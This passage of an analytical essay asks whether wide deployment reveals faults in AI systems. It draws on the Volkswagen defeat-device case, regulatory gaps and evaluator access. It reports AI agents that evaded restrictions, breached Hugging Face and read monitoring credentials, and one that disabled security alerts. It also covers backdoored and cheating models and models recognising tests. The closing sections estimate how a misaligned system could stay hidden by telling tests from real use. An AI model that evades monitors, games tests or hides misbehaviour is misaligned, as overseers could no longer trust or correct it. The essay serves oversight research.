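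Cases missing from the table are a more serious problem. When an agent damages only its developer's systems, there is no outside victim to report it, and the developer may have no duty to publish. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' messages in May, but OpenAI did not describe those events until its report of 26 August, and it might never have done so without the Hugging Face breach. Internal monitoring can also become a target. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Known incidents therefore probably overrepresent those that outsiders could notice, and the true average lag for internal faults could be longer than the table suggests.

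Internal and public use differ partly because the developers had removed some safeguards from the models under test to measure what the models could do. OpenAI says the guardrails on its released products would have identified the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents and found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all of them. The companies ran these tests themselves, after they knew what to look for, but the results suggest that release brings closer supervision by the developer as well as more outside observers.

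### Legal duties that begin at release

The EU AI Act mostly regulates models that a company places on the EU market. Its preamble says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the computing threshold for systemic risk, which can happen before release. But most of the Act may not apply to a research model that the company never intends to sell.

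The Act's exemption for testing before release is hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach. An internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the breach. OpenAI sells the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, though it had fewer safeguards in the test than it has for customers.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, which the law defines as making the model available to others. But large developers must report to the state on internal use whether or not they release the model. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which matters because employees may be the only people who see them.

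SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, whether or not the model is on sale. The definition mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with some cases where a model deceives its developer. A computer break-in that injures nobody could easily fall outside it. Laws on hacking and data breaches still apply, but victims can't use them until they know about the break-in.

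Companies' voluntary rules can also leave a gap around internal deployment. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists criticisms of Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the company's "frontier compliance framework", created alongside its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### New monitoring

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and some of its riskier training. It built a classifier that monitors tests as they run, blocks escape attempts before they take effect, and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models. External testers must now meet new requirements, such as checking that a test is sealed off before it begins. OpenAI's plans include more monitoring of models' written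 reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents it already knew about. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's claim that the systems were simulated misled them too.

### Evaluators inside the companies

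Outside investigators' first access to the Hugging Face case was brief. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, according to Greenblatt (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. This excluded the warnings of May and June, which are the most useful events for judging why OpenAI didn't act sooner.

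METR then called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four incidents provides some of this access. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

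Anthropic went further on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can remove limited categories of information, such as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

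An earlier review had much tighter terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. Still, when a company can veto a review, readers have to wonder whether other reviews went unpublished.

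With more access, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question that would have been hard to assess from outside. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

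There are few evaluators for the amount of work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He wants their number to grow with the models' capability. The platform with about 30,000 agents would have about 5,000 for each evaluator. The six can read only a tiny fraction of that work, but they can plant test cases to see whether the company's monitors catch them, or check what happened after past alarms. At OpenAI, an outsider with employee-level access in late June could have asked why staff had let the evaluation continue.

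## Faults that more observers do not reveal

More observers help only if each has some chance of recognising the fault (d in the earlier formulas). This applies to both users and evaluators inside the company. If d is zero for ordinary users, a billion of them will produce no more reports of the fault than a thousand would.

### Behaviour that needs a rare condition

Some faults appear only in particular circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an example from August 2026, when Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that tended to reward cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks, but it refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. It agreed to such requests once the researchers told it that its work would be graded and made a grader visible. Few customers would create those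 conditions by accident, so this part of the fault could have gone unnoticed through years of ordinary use.

Wide use helps reveal faults that appear only under rare conditions, because those conditions occur more often when a system is used more. But they may occur mostly when nobody is watching, such as when an agent works overnight on tasks that only a program checks.

The condition may also lie in the future. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a study of models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Before 2024, users who gave the true date could not have seen the fault, no matter how many there were. Standard safety training did not reliably remove it. In both studies the researchers made the models faulty on purpose, so the results show that such faults are possible but are little evidence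 of how often ordinary training produces them.

### Harm spread thinly over many people

A patient left out of a care programme sees only that one decision and can't compare it with others. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra medical support. The algorithm used each patient's predicted costs as a stand-in for illness. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. American health systems applied algorithms of this kind to about 200 million people a year, but the evidence came from the records of about 50,000 patients at one hospital.

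Having more records makes it easier to find faults by comparing groups. Suppose a hiring program lowers one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. Among a million applicants from that group, 10,000 lose an interview, and none of them can tell. A comparison of about 13,500 applicants from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any large employer could have enough records, but somebody has to know which group each applicant belongs to and decide to make the comparison.

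### Errors that users cannot judge

Economists call products "credence goods" when buyers cannot judge their quality even after using them, as with some car repairs and medical treatments. Much AI output is similar. People often ask a chatbot about tax law because they don't know it themselves, and a wrong answer may have no visible consequence for years.

Training on human approval can make this worse. In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and its solutions to programming problems. After training on human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for programming. The time limit probably made judging harder than it would be for a user who checks answers carefully, though many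 users don't.

A large audience includes some experts. If one in 10,000 people who receive a certain wrong answer is a specialist who would recognise the error, and one in 20 of those specialists reports it, the chance that a given recipient reports the error, d, is one in 200,000. The first report comes after about 200,000 wrong answers. The wait could be longer, because specialists have less need to ask the question. A few specialists testing the system on questions they can already answer would find the error much sooner.

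### The Volkswagen emissions case

Volkswagen sold diesel cars for about seven years with software that recognised official emissions tests. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software turned the full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Volkswagen said in September 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* put the number sold in the United States since 2008 at roughly 482,000.

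The software could recognise a test because the official procedure was predictable. For example, nobody steers the car while its wheels turn on a laboratory's rollers. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the agency's notice of violation, which lists the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure among the software's inputs.

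Millions of drivers failed to notice Volkswagen's excess emissions because they could not see or measure nitrogen oxides, and their cars ran well. The harm fell on everyone who breathed the air, including people who had never been in a Volkswagen. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the excess emissions had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States, but nobody could have identified those deaths individually.

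The discovery came from a project by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, which hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads. According to a timeline by CAFEE (2019), the university's emissions research centre, the ICCT wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low emissions. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

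The team put portable instruments in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres. It also had two of the cars tested in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it harder to blame diesel engines or American roads in general.

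High emissions on the road did not by themselves prove cheating. ICCT (2014) compiled measurements from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, which on average emitted about seven times the European limit. The official test was gentler than real driving, which could explain some of that gap.

More than two years passed between the American road tests and an explanation. The team tested the cars between March and May 2013 and submitted its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and announced a voluntary recall that December. California's regulator, CARB, tested the repaired cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted using the software on 3 September 2015, after the regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. CARB's announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credits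 the independent road tests with raising the question.

Testing two Volkswagens was enough to reveal the fault because it occurred on almost any ordinary drive. The same method would have failed if the cars had polluted on only one journey in 10 million. The case therefore strongly supports measuring a system outside its official tests, but only for faults that are common there. The case also led to less predictable testing. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that the EPA told manufacturers it would add evaluations designed to look for defeat devices.

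### How well AI models recognise tests

An AI model can behave differently in a test without special software, because it can pick up clues from the text it receives. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, showed that OpenAI's o3 sometimes recognised alignment tests and that this affected how often it misbehaved.

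*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traces this to one part of o3's training, in which the model practised difficult tasks before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model recognised the test's purpose in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. The model's rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the tests, so recognising their purpose did not make it behave better.

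A model's written reasoning is an incomplete measure of its thinking. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, later training cut misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight or rewards from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing such thoughts down. The same doubt applies to Apollo's finding, reported by Forkast, that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

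Researchers can avoid this problem by asking models directly. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial model families the newest model scored highest. These scores show how well models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

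Developers can also look in a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an Anthropic analysis that linked such signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's automated audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card hardly reports whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

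Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models' ability to recognize when they are being tested rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Suppressing a model's internal signs of test awareness is the nearest equivalent to switching off a suspected defeat device. Anthropic tried this with Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, suppressing one signal led to a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, while other signals and random changes had much smaller effects. This suggests that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. For the later Opus 4.8, Anthropic described the behavioural effects of test awareness and reasoning about grading as modest.

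*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a larger effect from a small experiment. On a task that offered a tempting chance to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced this to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated very little on most tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative, and tested the effect of the added line on only one task.

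A larger study found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and similar obstacles in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and they mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

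The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The test cases only roughly matched real use, so differences in the tasks may explain part of the gap.

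A model that recognises it is being tested can look better or worse than it is, and the size of the effect differs between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that in one case an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

More realistic tests reduce the problem, and OpenAI's replayed conversations were hard for a model to tell from real ones. But according to Infobae's summary of OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), newer models notice inconsistent tool responses and artificial obstacles more easily, so they may recognize tests that seemed realistic to earlier models.

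### What a clean record covers

A billion actions without a fault limit the fault rate only for the mix of situations that occurred. Suppose an agent could have switched off its own monitoring unnoticed in ten of those cases. The rule of three limits the overall fault rate to about 3 in a billion, but ten cases without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of up to 26% in that situation. If the situation never arose, the record sets no limit on the fault rate there.

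The most dangerous situations may be the ones that have come up least often. Companies tend to give an agent more authority after it has done well with less, so its record comes mainly from the period when it could do little damage. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi similarly argues that the absence of a disaster across the industry so far is only modest evidence against rising risk, because the systems keep becoming more capable.

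The opposing argument is that wide use creates situations no tester would have invented. Infobae mentions a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notices. OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that internal use had revealed failures its earlier tests had missed. It replayed some of these cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misaligned actions.

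Each new user adds some variety as well as volume to the record of how a system behaves. The gain shrinks as users repeat one another's requests, and even a very varied record cannot show how the system would act with authority that nobody has yet given it.

### What a misaligned system would need to stay hidden

Wide use can expose a misaligned system only if the system's aims sometimes affect what it does and it sometimes mistakes a watched situation for an unwatched one. Current models make many such mistakes. If the scores follow a bell curve, Li and colleagues' best result of 0.89 means mistaking about 20% of watched situations for unwatched ones, and about 20% of unwatched situations for watched ones.

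Suppose a system takes 1 billion actions a day, of which one in 1,000 is a test. It has an opportunity to misbehave in one action in a million, equally often in tests and in real use, and takes every opportunity it believes is real. It then has about one opportunity a day in a test. If it mistakes 20% of tests for real use, testing exposes it after about five days, even if nobody notices its misbehavior in real use. By then it has misbehaved about 4,000 times in real use. If it mistakes only one test in 10,000, testing takes about 27 years to expose it.

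The system could avoid some of these mistakes by acting only when it was nearly certain, but it would then pass up most real opportunities. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reported that models in 2025 also tended to guess too often that they were being tested. A model with that bias might behave well in much of its real work only because it suspected a test.

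A single slip can point to a wider problem because all copies of a model share the same weights. A developer with a transcript of one copy misbehaving can run the same situation thousands of times and search its records for similar cases. But someone must first recognise the misbehaviour. OpenAI's staff saw agents evading restrictions weeks before the Hugging Face breach without realising how important this was, and a model's error can look the same as deliberate misconduct in a transcript.

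A misaligned system could stay hidden in wide use by recognising tests and monitoring almost perfectly and behaving consistently across billions of different inputs. No published evidence shows a current model doing this, although Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

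A much less capable system could also escape detection. If it misbehaves only when given an opportunity that nobody has yet given it, it can behave well everywhere else without pretending or recognising tests. Its harm might also be spread too thinly for any one user to notice, or consist of errors that users can't recognise. Finding these faults requires someone to create the missing opportunity in a safe setting, compare large groups of users, or check answers against expert knowledge.
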